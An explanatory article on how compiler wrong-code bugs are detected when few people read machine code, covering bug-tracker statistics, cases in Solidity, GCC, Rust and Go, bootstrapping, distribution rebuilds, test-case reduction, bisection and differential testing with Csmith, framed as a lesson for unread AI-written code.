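# How compiler bugs are caught when few people read machine code, and what that implies for AI-written code

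## What is a miscompilation, and who still reads what compilers produce?

People write software as source code, in languages such as C, Rust or Fortran, which a trained reader can follow. Processors run machine code, which consists of long sequences of numeric instructions for small steps such as fetching a value from memory or adding two numbers. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, and almost nobody reads the result. A miscompilation, or wrong-code bug, is a compiler error that silently turns a valid program into machine code that does something else.

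Since the late 1950s, programmers have relied on machine code that they do not read. The same may now be happening with source code, because language models can write it from instructions in ordinary language and people may run it without reading it. The long history of compiler bugs shows how people find errors in code they rely on but do not read, and some of those methods might also work on AI-written code.

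### From source to machine code

A compiler works in stages. Its front end reads the text, works out the structure of each statement and checks that names and types fit together. The next stage rewrites the program in an intermediate representation, an internal form that is simpler than source code and does not yet depend on one processor. Take the C statement `return x + 1 > x;`, which tests whether a number plus one is larger than the number. The computer scientist John Regehr, in *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, shows it in the intermediate representation of LLVM, a toolkit that the Clang and Rust compilers both use. With friendlier names it looks like this:

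```
%sum    = add nsw i32 %x, 1
%bigger = icmp sgt i32 %sum, %x
ret i1 %bigger
```

These lines add 1 to a 32-bit integer, compare the sum with the original and return a one-bit result. Some compilers use several such forms in sequence. *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs* (2025) describes how Rust's compiler enforces the language's memory rules on its "mid-level" representation, optimises the program there, and then produces LLVM's version.

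Much of the difficulty is in the optimisation passes, the steps in which the compiler rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller. IBM's first FORTRAN compiler, finished in 1957, already had sophisticated ones. To find an entry in a table, a program can multiply the column number by the column length and add the row number. Inside a loop, it can skip the multiplication and add a fixed amount to the previous address, but this gives the right address only if the row and column numbers change in even steps. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that the team he led applied this shortcut only where FORTRAN's own loop statement controlled those numbers. Nearly every optimisation has a condition like this, and a pass that checks its condition too loosely will produce wrong code. After these passes, the back end turns the result into instructions for a particular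 processor.

### Four kinds of compiler fault

Compilers also fail in other ways, most of which are easier to notice. The public bug tracker for GCC, a free compiler for C, C++ and other languages, sorts reports by keyword and keeps running totals.

| Fault | GCC keyword | Reports to date | What the programmer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler crash | ice-on-valid-code | 14,374 | An error message and no program |
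| Miscompilation | wrong-code | 9,685 | Correct source, wrong program |
| Soundness bug | accepts-invalid (nearest match) | 2,527 | Faulty source, and a program that matches it |
| Missed optimisation | missed-optimization | 8,627 | Correct source, correct but slower program |

A soundness bug makes a compiler accept a program that its language's safety rules should reject. GCC's keyword is only a loose match, because C has few such rules and the keyword covers any invalid program that the compiler accepts. Rust promises much more safety, and the Rust project's *Issue triaging* guide has a separate label for unsoundness. *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs* cites a recent case in which the Rust compiler accepted a program that could keep using memory after freeing it.

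A soundness bug also passes without a warning, but the defect is in the source, where a careful reviewer or another tool could still find it. Reading the source can't reveal a miscompilation, because the source is correct. An OpenBSD developer commenting on Regehr's post *Are Compilers Getting More or Less Reliable?* wrote that when the compiler crashes, developers turn down the optimisation level and move on, while wrong code sends them "looking for source bugs that don't exist".

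GCC's official bug guidance, *Managing Bugs (Bugzilla and the Testsuite)*, ranks silently generating wrong code as equal in importance to crashing on valid code. Accepting invalid programs ranks lower, and missing optimisations lower still. In 2007, a contributor proposed a special keyword for silent errors, calling them "especially nasty". Buck (2007), in *special keyword for silent wrong-code bugs*, replied that the existing keyword plus top priority would be enough.

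### A rule with its arguments swapped

Solidity is the most popular language for smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often move money. Ethereum's virtual machine works on numbers 32 bytes long, and its instruction `byte(i, x)` picks out byte number `i` of `x`, counting from 0 at the most significant end. Byte 31 is therefore the last one. A compiler can get the last byte of `X` another way, with `and(X, 0xff)`, which keeps the final eight bits and blanks the rest. Version 0.5.5 of the Solidity compiler contained an optimisation rule meant to make that replacement, with the arguments the wrong way round:

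```
intended:  byte(31, X)  becomes  and(X, 0xff)
actual:    byte(X, 31)  becomes  and(X, 0xff)
```

Shastry (2026), in *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler*, a study of bugs that a random-testing tool found, gives a small program that sets it off. Without its comments it comes to this:

```
function byteIndexedBy(n) -> o { o := byte(n, 31) }
sstore(0, byteIndexedBy(1))
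```

The program takes byte 1 of the number 31 and stores it in slot 0 of the contract's permanent storage. Written in 32 bytes, 31 is thirty-one zero bytes followed by one byte holding 31. Byte 1 is zero, so the program should store 0. The faulty rule matches `byte(n, 31)` and turns it into `and(n, 0xff)`. Since `n` is 1 here, the contract stores 1 instead.

Both versions give 0 for `n` = 0 and 31 for `n` = 31, so a tester who tried only the first and last positions would have missed the error.

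The harm was probably slight. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Solidity Optimizer and ABIEncoderV2 Bug* (2019), the rule was unlikely to apply unless a developer had written low-level code by hand, and a corrected compiler was released three weeks after the faulty one. The Foundation also warned that vulnerability detectors that work on source code miss such bugs, which exist only in the compiled output. It recommended thorough end-to-end tests, saying that compiler bugs tend to show up as invalid data. This is sound advice, but a test would catch this bug only if the tester knew that the stored value should be 0.

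### When the program is at fault

Nobody disputed whose mistake the Solidity rule was, but in C people can argue about that for years because some operations have undefined behaviour. This means the C standard sets no requirements for them, so any compiler output is allowed. As ian (2007) wrote on GCC's bug tracker, in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, "the compiler can do anything at all".

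Adding to a signed integer until it overflows is one such operation. In January 2007 a programmer complained that GCC had deleted this safety check:

```
assert(a + 100 > a);
```

An `assert` stops the program if its condition is false. The largest ordinary integer on most machines is 2,147,483,647, and adding 100 to it usually wraps round to a negative number, so the check should fail. But the condition is true whenever the addition stays in range, and when it does not, the behaviour is undefined and any outcome is allowed. The compiler can therefore treat the condition as always true and delete the check. In the LLVM fragment above, the marker `nsw` ("no signed wrap") records the same permission, which lets the compiler reduce `x + 1 > x` to `true`. A participant in the dispute, rguenth (2007), reported in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away* that the program, compiled with an old GCC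 release, passed the check and printed −2147483549 as the sum.

GCC's *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away* (2007) is a bug report about the compiler removing an overflow check. The reporter protested that such checks guard against security holes. The reply was that signed overflow is undefined, and that anyone who wants it to wrap can use unsigned integers or the option `-fwrapv`. In *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475 |assert(int+100 > int)|*, posted to a security mailing list, Guninski (2019) noted that Clang keeps the check with optimisation off and removes it at a high setting. The same compiler can therefore turn one source file into two programs that behave differently, and by the standard neither is a miscompilation.

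This matters for detection because a program whose behaviour changes when optimisation is turned on looks, from outside, just like one that has been miscompiled. GCC's bug-reporting instructions therefore ask people to suspect their own code first. If `-fwrapv` or a few similar options make a difference, they say, "your code is probably not correct". Regehr thinks many developers, especially kernel developers, write for a slightly different language from the one that compiler developers implement. The LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) explains that C is not a "high level assembler", though many C programmers think of it as a thin layer over machine instructions.

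### Why there is no answer key

Even when the source program is valid, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine that an output is wrong. A crash is easy to recognize because the compiler stops with an error message, but incorrect machine code may give no such signal. Many different instruction sequences are correct translations of the same source, so comparing the output with a model answer would flag good code as bad, and a new program has no model answer anyway. The tester can run the compiled program instead, but then someone has to know what it should have printed.

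One substitute is to compile the same program in several ways and compare the results. Regehr did this with 100,000 random C programs, each of which finished by printing a checksum of its variables. Nobody knew the right checksum, but it should not have changed with the optimisation level. GCC 2.7.2.3, a release from the 1990s, crashed 13,866 times and silently produced wrong code 239 times. The GCC of 2013 crashed four times and produced wrong code three times. Clang did not crash, but produced wrong code seven times. Regehr points out that some of this improvement is an artefact, since both newer compilers had already been extensively tested this way and the old one never had. Shastry acknowledges that comparison misses a bug when both versions share it, because their results agree.

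### How programmers stopped reading the output

The direct alternative is to read the machine code. Backus writes that before 1954 nearly all programmers worked in machine language or in assembly language, its symbolic form. They knew the instructions because they had written them. They distrusted "automatic programming" with some reason, since the available systems slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten and their promoters oversold them. When Backus and two colleagues toured IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, listeners did not believe that a compiler could produce efficient code. Backus himself feared that FORTRAN would fail if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, but he says little about any fear that compiled programs might be wrong.

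Compiler output was hard to follow from the start. Backus recalls that it would "startle the programmers who studied it". It contained jumps that matched no statement in the source, and the same loop statement might produce no instructions in one place and many scattered instructions in another. Even the team that built the compiler was astonished, though whoever wrote each part could explain what that part had done.

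Users soon found that they could manage without reading the machine code. *Fortran Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber, Best and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours as 47 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, and the programmer found the mistake from the printed results, without tracing the instructions or dumping the machine's memory. This is a single example chosen by the compiler's makers, but it shows the work saved, since the programmer had 47 statements to check instead of about 1,000 instructions. By the autumn of 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half the machine instructions for the 66 or so IBM 704 computers then in use.

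The compiler itself had bugs. Through the summer of 1957 customers reported them by telegram, letter and telephone, and IBM sent out punched cards with corrections. People stopped reading the compiler's output while it was still visibly faulty, because the compiler saved so much labour and because IBM was fixing the bugs they reported.

### Who still reads it

Most programmers today write, test and debug at the level of source code. Compiler engineers also read intermediate representations and assembly listings to find the pass that went wrong. GCC's developers don't want full listings in bug reports, since they can regenerate them, though a reporter may quote the lines that look wrong. Application developers occasionally have to read assembly too. Biveinis (2016), in *GCC 5 and 6 miscompile mach_parse_compressed*, reported a fault in the compiled code for a MySQL function that reads a number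 between one and five bytes long, depending on its first byte. The compiler had emitted instructions that loaded four bytes before checking the first. The extra bytes didn't affect the result, which was correct, but near the end of a buffer the program read memory it should not have touched.

Performance specialists read the small parts of a program where it spends most of its time, to check whether the compiler produced fast code. Reverse engineers read machine code because they don't have the source, as with malware or commercial programs whose source is secret. Blockchain contracts can require similar work. When the Ethereum Foundation looked for contracts that a separate encoder bug might have damaged, it counted about 2,500 that used the suspect feature, and many of those had no verified source code.

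All of these people choose what to read, but developers of the most critical avionics software have to account for the whole program. They follow DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B of 1992. Its strictest level, A, covers software such as flight controls. Developers must show that their tests exercise every part of the program, and they may measure this on the source code. However, a compiler may add code, such as a check that an array index is within bounds, and measuring coverage on the source cannot show whether any test exercised the added branch. For level A, developers must therefore identify any object code (the compiler's machine-code output) that they cannot trace to a source statement, and verify it separately. In *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the toolmaker LDRA, Morton explains that for the array check, the reviewer confirms that the limits are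 those of the right array and that the code compares the right index.

The aim is only to find untested additions, and catching wrong translations of ordinary statements is left largely to the tests. In a 2002 position paper that Morton quotes, the certification authorities accept a manual review of the complete program, with source and assembly listings together. More often, developers compile a representative sample of language constructs and study the result, or use a study from the compiler's vendor, such as AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* for one version of its Ada compiler. Morton sees two weaknesses in sampling. The findings hold only for one compiler version with one set of options, which gives companies a reason not to upgrade even when the old version has known problems. The method also depends on the compiler translating a construct the same way in every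 combination, which real compilers may not do.

Airbus dealt with that second weakness by making the compiler's output repetitive. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) explain in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* that engineers draw the flight-control laws as diagrams built from a limited set of symbols, and a generator turns each symbol into a fixed piece of C. The company treated its commercial compiler as a "black box" and forbade all optimisation, so that each symbol would always compile to the same pattern of instructions. Engineers could then verify each pattern thoroughly instead of going through the whole program after every change. This made the code slower, so the team tried to regain some speed with CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. Airbus has since adopted it, according to *Software is infrastructure*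 (2025).

Software now does part of the tracing as well. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, 2015) describes an analyser built to trace object code to source for an Airbus control system. The certification authorities accepted the workflow for level A.

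## Who finds compiler bugs, and at what stage?

Few people read machine code, so most compiler bugs are found when a program misbehaves. Some are caught before release, in the compiler's own tests or in a trial rebuild of other people's software. The rest reach users, who usually blame their own code at first. In the cases below, people read the machine code only after something had failed, to find out why.

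### Tests with known answers

Compiler developers keep a regression suite, a large collection of small programs whose correct behaviour someone has worked out in advance. After fixing a bug, they normally add the program that exposed it, so that they will notice if the bug returns. The suite gives developers known correct results to check the compiler against, but only for programs that somebody thought to include.

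GCC's test suite held 36,966 programs, averaging 32 lines each, when Sun, Le and colleagues used it for *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM* (2016). The suite compiles some of them, the "torture tests", repeatedly at different optimisation levels, so the number of individual checks is far higher. Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm processors, ran the suite on a 64-bit Arm machine and got 965,788 passes and 162 unexpected failures, compared with 165 in the previous run. A suite this large always has some failures, so developers look for tests that passed last time and fail now.

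Many compiler bugs are triggered by programs that differ only slightly from those in the compiler's test suite. Sun and colleagues made small changes to GCC's test programs, compiled the results with GCC and LLVM, and found 18 bugs that crashed one compiler or the other. Developers had fixed or confirmed 12 of them by the time the study came out.

Compilers also contain assertions that check their own operation. A failed assertion can make the compiler crash instead of miscompiling the program, and users are more likely to notice a crash. Regehr counted roughly 12,000 assertions in the 2013 version of GCC, compared with fewer than 500 in the 1990s release.

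### A compiler that compiles itself

GCC is a large program in its own right, so its developers can use it as a test case. The standard build has three stages:

1. An existing compiler builds the new GCC from source.
2. The resulting GCC compiles the same source again.
3. The GCC from stage 2 compiles it once more.

The build then compares the stage 2 and stage 3 compilers, which should be identical. The stage 1 and stage 2 compilers come from the same source, so they should translate any program in the same way, even though different compilers built them. If the new GCC has miscompiled part of itself, the stage 2 compiler may behave differently from the stage 1 compiler. Stage 3 will then differ from stage 2, which reveals the error without anyone having to know what the right machine code looks like.

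The method misses any error that GCC's own source never triggers, because the two compilers still match. The comparison can also fail for mundane reasons. In *sys-devel/gcc*, a change to Gentoo Linux's GCC package, Trofimovich (2019) attributed a failure on Itanium processors to "label wibble".

Clang developers can also build their compiler in stages. Secret Club's *'Reflections on Trusting Trust', but completely by accident this time* (2024) describes a case in which a faulty Clang produced a second Clang with a new fault. An experienced developer had made a mistake in LLVM's loop vectoriser, the pass that rewrites a loop to handle several items at a time. The project found and reversed the change in about a week, but in the meantime someone had used the faulty Clang to compile Clang itself. The first compiler translated one test program correctly, while the second, built from the same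 source, left a block of constants out of the result.

This happened only when the second compiler ran on a 64-bit Arm processor. On an ordinary PC both compilers gave identical output. To find the cause, the blogger saved LLVM's intermediate representation from a good build and a bad one, 2.5 gigabytes each, and went through about 29,000 lines of differences by hand. Near the end, the blogger found a change in the compiled code for a loop in a function that rearranges the elements of a vector. So a mistake in one pass had damaged an unrelated part of the next compiler, even though the source code for that part was correct.

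The miscompilation "impacted basically no-one", in the post's words, because developers replaced the bad version almost at once. The original report is in the bug tracker of Chromium, Google's browser project, which builds with very recent versions of Clang. Projects that do this run into bugs that people who wait for a release never see.

### Rebuilding other people's software

Linux distributions include thousands of programs besides the compiler, many with their own tests, and packagers can compile them all with a compiler that hasn't been released yet. Trofimovich, a packager, does this with GCC. In 2024, about four months into the development of GCC 15, Trofimovich posted *gcc-15 bugs, pile 1*, a list of 19 bug reports from that work.

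Two of the 19 were not caused by GCC. Of the other 17, six were plain compiler crashes, on programs including the Linux kernel and the numerical library NumPy. In at least five, GCC generated wrong code. The rest included a memory leak that made GCC run out of memory and a header file that GCC would no longer accept in a common form. One bug appeared both as a crash while GCC was compiling itself and as wrong code in the encryption library libgcrypt.

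The oddest case surfaced in zlib, a widely used compression library. GCC's developers had added optimisations for code that caps a number at the largest value its type can hold, and a typo had swapped the two sides of a comparison. According to Trofimovich, well-behaved inputs caused no trouble. But one of zlib's tests deliberately attempts an out-of-range memory access that should crash the program, and that test failed with the new GCC. The fix swapped two arguments back in three places. As with the Solidity rule, someone reading the compiler's source could in principle have spotted the mistake, but the GCC developers who read it before accepting it did not.

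The kind of program also seems to matter more than its size. Highway, a library for doing arithmetic on many numbers at once, accounted for four of the reports in the tally, while all of LLVM accounted for one. Two of Highway's reports came from its test suite. A compiler crash stops the build, but wrong code gets through a rebuild unless the package has tests, the packager runs them, and one of them checks the affected result.

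Fedora, another Linux distribution, rebuilt packages with GCC 15 as a trial before adopting it. *Tracker bug for issues found in GCC 15 mass prebuild* (Malcolm, 2024) links to 57 reports. The tracker doesn't separate compiler errors from faults in packages or give the number of packages tried, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

The difference matters because deliberate changes in a new compiler break many packages. According to its porting guide, GCC 15 now uses the 2023 version of the C standard by default, and some older programs are not valid under it. For Trofimovich, the most disruptive change was the removal of one line from a C++ header file. Programs that had accidentally relied on that line, including the games Widelands and Wesnoth, stopped compiling. A packager has to sort through these failures to find the ones caused by compiler bugs.

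The Rust project runs a similar exercise, called Crater, which builds and tests large numbers of published Rust packages with a new compiler. Rust's *T-compiler Meeting Agenda 2024-06-13* (2024) describes a regression (something that used to work and no longer did) that a Crater run revealed before anyone had reported it. A developer proposed adding the fix to the beta version. The agenda does not describe the regression as a miscompilation, but miscompilations do reach the beta stage. Rust's *T-compiler Meeting Agenda 2025-10-16* (2025) lists proposed beta fixes for two, one caused by an LLVM optimisation and the other by an earlier change to Rust's own optimiser.

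### When a user's program fails

The bugs that remain after all this are likely to be rare or to depend on unusual conditions. Secret Club's author thinks a released compiler will probably not break anything for people who use common options and processors. An OpenBSD developer commenting on Regehr's post wrote that GCC bugs were relatively rare on ordinary PC processors but much more frequent on chips such as the m68k, and Regehr agreed that compilers for other architectures were buggier. One explanation is that these compilers have fewer users. The developer offered another, that old chips have strange rules about registers and are harder to write a compiler for.

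Late discovery also means more work, because correcting the compiler does not fix the programs it has already built. In *Crashes with GCC 15.2*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, hmh (2025) wrote that a distribution has to find and rebuild everything the bad compiler built, while making sure that the build machines no longer have that compiler installed.

A user who runs into a compiler bug first has to work out that the compiler is at fault. Programmers suspect their own code first, and they have reason to. Sun and colleagues found that developers had closed 10.4% of GCC reports and 6.7% of LLVM reports as invalid. In some of these the program had undefined behaviour, and in others the reporter had misunderstood the language standard or the bug was in different software. The GCC project asks people to turn on extra warnings before reporting that GCC has miscompiled their code, and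 to recompile with sanitizers, which are options that make a program check itself for memory errors and undefined behaviour as it runs.

The next step is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the failure goes away. Most people start with the optimisation level, but the result can be hard to interpret. In *Different outputs compared to GCC 11- and MSVC/Clang*, a thread on GCC's bug list, a user reported that a program processed all its inputs at levels 1 and 2, processed none at level 3, and failed on one input with optimisation off. That last failure is hard to blame on the optimiser, even though the level 3 result looks like an optimiser bug. Someone replied that this felt like undefined behaviour, and suggested running the program under Valgrind, which detects memory errors.

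### A line of Rust that should have made no difference

*bool as u32* (Parsa G., 2026) describes a cleaner comparison. Parsa was tidying the parser of a JavaScript engine written in Rust. One function checked whether the next input symbol was the expected one and, if so, moved the current position forward by one. The old version used an `if`. The new version stored the result of the check in `x`, converted it to a number (1 for true, 0 for false), and added that number to the position.

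With this change the parser rejected an ordinary `for` loop. Parsa wondered whether the conversion really worked that way, and spelled it out:

```
self.0 += x as u32;                 // parser fails
self.0 += if x { 1 } else { 0 };    // parser works
```

The two lines mean the same thing, so suspicion moved to the compiler. Parsa had already looked at the machine code for the small function on its own and been pleased with it. It was correct and a few bytes shorter than before. The error appeared only after the compiler merged the function into a much larger one that handles `for` statements.

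Parsa then read the assembly for the larger function. After finding the opening parenthesis, the program could jump to the code for ordinary expressions without stepping past the parenthesis or checking whether the next word was `var`. That fits the error message, which was about `var` appearing where an expression should have been. Someone who reviewed only the small function, in source or machine code, would have found nothing wrong.

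### Weeks of work on two instructions

Parsa could repeat the failure at will, but engineers at Cloudflare had a service that crashed only occasionally, and only on machines with Arm processors. Cloudflare, which handles 84 million web requests a second, describes the search in *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025).

The engineers first blamed the crashes on rare memory corruption and left them alone. When the crashes continued, they noticed a link with some old error-handling code. They removed that code, the crashes stopped, and they thought the problem was solved. A month later the crashes were back, at up to 30 a day, and the engineers could no longer link them to anything. The coincidence had delayed them, because removing the code had seemed to fix a fault that was somewhere else.

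A report on Go's public tracker described almost the same symptoms. The engineers compared it with their own crashes and saw that both programs used a library called Netlink, and that every crash of one type had happened while the same Netlink function was running. Netlink was a plausible cause because it uses Go's "unsafe" memory operations, but the engineers read through its code and found nothing wrong.

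The breakthrough came from a core dump, a copy of a program's memory at the moment it crashes. The Netlink function had stopped between these two instructions:

```
ADD $80, RSP, RSP
ADD $(16<<12), RSP, RSP
```

`RSP` is the stack pointer, which marks where the current function's working data begins. When a function finishes, it moves the pointer back to where its caller's data starts. Here that meant adding 65,616, but an addition instruction on these processors has room for only a 12-bit number, optionally shifted. Go's compiler therefore split the addition in two, adding first 80 and then 65,536.

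The two additions are harmless if one runs immediately after the other. But Go's runtime, the support code built into every Go program, interrupts any function that has run for more than 10 milliseconds. If the interruption fell between the two additions, the stack pointer pointed into the middle of the function's data. When Go's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, traced the chain of function calls from that pointer, it read meaningless data as the address of the calling function, and the program usually crashed.

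After finding the cause, the engineers wrote a short program that repeatedly called a function with a 64-kilobyte buffer while the garbage collector ran continuously. It crashed after about a minute and a half. The program used only Go's standard library, so Netlink was not to blame. They reported the bug, and Go's developers soon fixed it by having the compiler prepare the full number first and add it in a single instruction. The engineers had still not explained why the same program did not crash when compiled with the Go version Cloudflare had in production, even though the compiled code still contained the two additions.

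The faulty code always gives the right answer unless an interruption falls in that one-instruction gap, so comparing outputs at different optimisation levels would almost certainly have missed the bug. Cloudflare found it because it runs so much software that an interruption fell in the gap several times a day.

### Making the failure small, and dating it

Cloudflare's engineers could write a small test program because they already understood the bug, but people usually need a small program before they can understand the bug. Test-case reduction tools such as Delta and C-Reduce produce one automatically. The tool deletes part of the failing program, compiles the rest and checks whether the failure is still there. If it is, the tool keeps the shorter version. Otherwise, it restores the deleted part and tries deleting another. This can take thousands of rounds. The check must also confirm that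 the program is still valid. Deleting the line that initialises a variable, for example, creates undefined behaviour, and the shorter program may then fail for a reason unrelated to the compiler bug.

Sun and colleagues found that 80% of the programs attached to bug reports had fewer than 45 lines. Most of these were presumably cut down from larger programs, so this isn't evidence that users run into compiler bugs mainly in short programs. Not every bug is easy to reduce in this way. Trofimovich found the GCC 15 errors in the general middle part of the compiler easy to reduce, but those in the later optimiser, which works close to machine level, "very elusive".

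Developers can use a small program that triggers a bug to find which compiler change introduced it. In this method, called bisection, they take a version that works and one that fails, build the version halfway between, and test it. Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so ten builds are enough for about a thousand changes. GCC's bug tracker has a keyword for reports that still need bisection.

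Confirming a compiler bug and identifying the change that caused it can be quick. On the morning of 26 June 2024, Su (2024), in *wrong code at -O{2,3} on x86_64-linux-gnu*, added a possibly related example to a report about that day's development version of GCC. Eighty minutes later, James (2024) updated the report, marking the bug as confirmed and adding the change that caused it to the title.

Bisection identifies the change after which the program began to fail, which isn't always the change that contains the mistake. GCC's *May 2024 Archives by thread* (2024) lists a report of a "Miscompilation", with the exact compiler change after which it appeared in the title. The program was SageMath, a mathematics package, and this was one of the two reports that Trofimovich later recorded as not GCC's fault. SageMath had relied on behavior that C does not guarantee when a program jumps out of a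 function and back, and the compiler change exposed the error.

### What the bug trackers record

Sun and colleagues collected every bug that GCC's and LLVM's developers had marked as fixed up to October 2015, and matched bugs to the changes that fixed them by the reference numbers in commit messages. The figures are a decade old and cover every kind of bug, from miscompilations to misleading error messages. They also include about 3,500 requests for improvements.

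| | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bugs in the study | 39,890 | 12,842 |
| Start of the period | August 1999 | October 2003 |
| Average size of the triggering program | 32 lines | 29 lines |
| Average size of the fix | 43 lines | 38 lines |
| Average time from report to closure | 200 days | 111 days |
| Bugs with no duplicate report | 90.1% | 94.7% |

More than half of the fixes changed a single function, and 92% involved fewer than 100 lines. So an error that can take weeks to trace tends to be a small mistake in one place, as it was in zlib's case.

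The times in the table run from report to fix, so they exclude the time a bug existed before anyone noticed it. They also exclude bugs that developers never fixed. GCC's developers confirmed reports faster than LLVM's developers did, but then took longer to fix the bugs. The number of unconfirmed LLVM reports was growing, which people in the project attributed to Apple moving developers to its Swift language.

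As the last row shows, nine out of ten GCC bugs have only one report in the tracker. Some people surely met the same bug, found the existing report and said nothing, and others never realised that the compiler was to blame. Even so, for most bugs the public record depends on a single person who filed a report. The GCC bug with the most duplicates (60) was a crash on the Linux kernel, which is about as visible as a compiler bug can be.

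Programmers leave a different kind of trace when they work around a compiler bug. For *Understanding Compiler Bugs in Real Development* (2025), Zhong searched GitHub for commit messages (the notes programmers attach to each change) that linked to a GCC or LLVM bug report. After removing duplicates and the compilers' own repositories, Zhong had 644 commits from 495 projects, citing 508 bugs. About four in five of these bugs appeared in only one commit.

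Fewer than half of the cited bugs had been fixed. Repairs took months or years, and most of the fixed bugs in GCC's C front end had taken more than 2,500 days. In 2023 the programmers of Microsoft's .NET Runtime worked around a crash caused by an LLVM bug that was still open two years after someone reported it.

This looks much worse than the 200 and 111 days in the earlier study, but the two samples are biased in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues counted only bugs that developers fixed. Zhong's sample favours bugs that went unfixed for longer, because a programmer who gets a corrected compiler within a week doesn't need to work around the bug. Some of the cited reports also don't describe errors in the compiled code. One long-lived example was an over-sensitive warning, reported in 2005 and fixed in 2022, and another was a complaint that GCC's developers had rejected as invalid.

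Most workarounds were small, around 10 changed lines for GCC bugs and 20 for LLVM bugs. Programmers turned off a compiler option or rewrote the few statements that triggered the bug. Workarounds were larger when a project used the broken feature in many places. When GCC got the order of some values wrong in a function for loading data into vector registers, the neural-network library XNNPACK changed 343 files to avoid the bug. Another library, SIMDe, called that function through a wrapper and needed to change only two lines.

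### How many bugs each kind of finder reports

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of GCC or LLVM bugs by who found them. The best-known figure is old. In *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, a thread on LLVM's discussion forum, Ometita recalled that Csmith, a generator of random C programs, had found 202 LLVM bugs, about 2% of all those reported at the time. Su's research group replied that it had filed 1,602 reports for GCC and LLVM together, of which developers had fixed 1,007. Those 1,007 equal about 2% of the 52,732 fixed bugs that the 2016 study, which Su also worked on, counted in the two compilers.

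Both percentages probably understate how much random testing helps find miscompilations, because the totals include missing features, bad error messages and requests for improvements. The C++ part of GCC alone accounted for 22% of its fixed bugs, while Sun and colleagues noted that researchers had concentrated on C compilers and done little for C++. Researchers could therefore have found much more than 2% of the wrong-code bugs, but nobody seems to have counted those bugs by who found them either.

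Zhong objects to earlier studies of bug reports because researchers and compiler developers file reports too, so the trackers don't reflect what ordinary programmers run into. For example, the test program in a June 2024 report on GCC's tracker ran correctly at the lowest level of optimisation, and failed only with three more options added, one to turn off a common optimisation and two to turn on others. Few people would build software that way, but the bug is real and counts as one wrong-code report, the same as a bug that corrupts a popular library.

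Other bugs are found but never reach a public tracker. One LLVM developer in Ometita's thread runs Csmith before submitting any change, and so removes the errors it catches before anyone else could report them. Azul Systems, which sells a Java platform built on LLVM, runs its own random tester around the clock. The tester regularly finds new regressions, and occasionally an error that has been in LLVM for a long time. Azul has no public list of these bugs, but its engineer wrote that the tester led to a sizeable part of the company's fixes to LLVM.

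## How can random programs expose wrong code when nobody knows the right output?

Regehr could test GCC and Clang with 100,000 random C programs without knowing the right outputs, because he only had to compare checksums that should have matched. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) named this method differential testing and described how the computer maker Digital used it on C compilers.

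### Comparing compilers with each other

The procedure has four steps, which a machine can repeat all night:

1. Generate a random program.
2. Compile it with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels.
3. Run every version.
4. Compare what they print, and keep the program if the outputs differ.

Most rounds find nothing, but computer time is cheap, and over millions of tests even a tiny failure rate produces a steady supply of bugs.

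If a program is valid and has only one correct output, but versions built by different compilers produce different outputs, that proves at least one compiler has miscompiled it, though not which one. If the outputs agree, the compilers may all be right or they may share a mistake, and either way the result covers only this one program.

Comparing outputs works only if the test program is valid. An overflow check like the one GCC deleted in 2007 can behave differently at different optimisation levels without any compiler being at fault, and a random generator will produce such code constantly unless it is designed to avoid it. McKeeman's team worked up through seven levels of test program. At the lowest level, random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, though one compiler crashed because a line was too long. Grammatically correct programs got further, and one compiler rejected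 the legal expression `1==1==1`. At the higher levels, most programs compiled and ran, so the team could compare their output, but many stopped early because they divided by zero. When two compilers disagreed, the tool reran the program with a check on every arithmetic operation and discarded it if a check failed.

The method found new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers that Digital used for comparison. Developers still disliked it, because it added work for teams that already had a backlog of customer complaints and because a test with 10,000 nested parentheses brought down a shared server.

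### How Csmith writes a valid program

McKeeman's tool looked for undefined behaviour after a program had run, whereas Csmith, from the University of Utah, generates programs that avoid it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard. They also count 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several results, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A Csmith program must never run into undefined behaviour, and its output must not depend on unspecified behaviour.

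Csmith builds each program piece by piece:

1. It invents some data types, each a record with several fields.
2. It starts a function and picks at random what comes next, such as a loop, an `if` or an assignment. A table of probabilities guides the choice, and a filter rejects anything illegal at that point.
3. It picks the variables and functions that the new piece needs, or invents them. If the piece calls a function that doesn't exist yet, Csmith writes that function before going on.
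4. It updates its records of where each pointer may point and which variables each piece may read or change. (A pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of another.)
5. It checks the new piece against these records, and discards the piece if it could cause undefined behaviour.
6. At the end it adds a main routine, which runs everything, combines the final values of the program's global variables into a checksum and prints it.

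Loops make the fifth step harder, because a later line can spoil an earlier one:

```
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
    *p = 3;
    ...
    p = 0;
}
```

The line `*p = 3` stores 3 in the variable `p` points to. On the first pass through the loop, `p` points to `i`, so the line was safe when Csmith wrote it. But the last line of the loop makes `p` point nowhere, so the same store has undefined behaviour on the second pass. After generating the whole loop, Csmith checks it again and deletes code from the end until the loop is safe.

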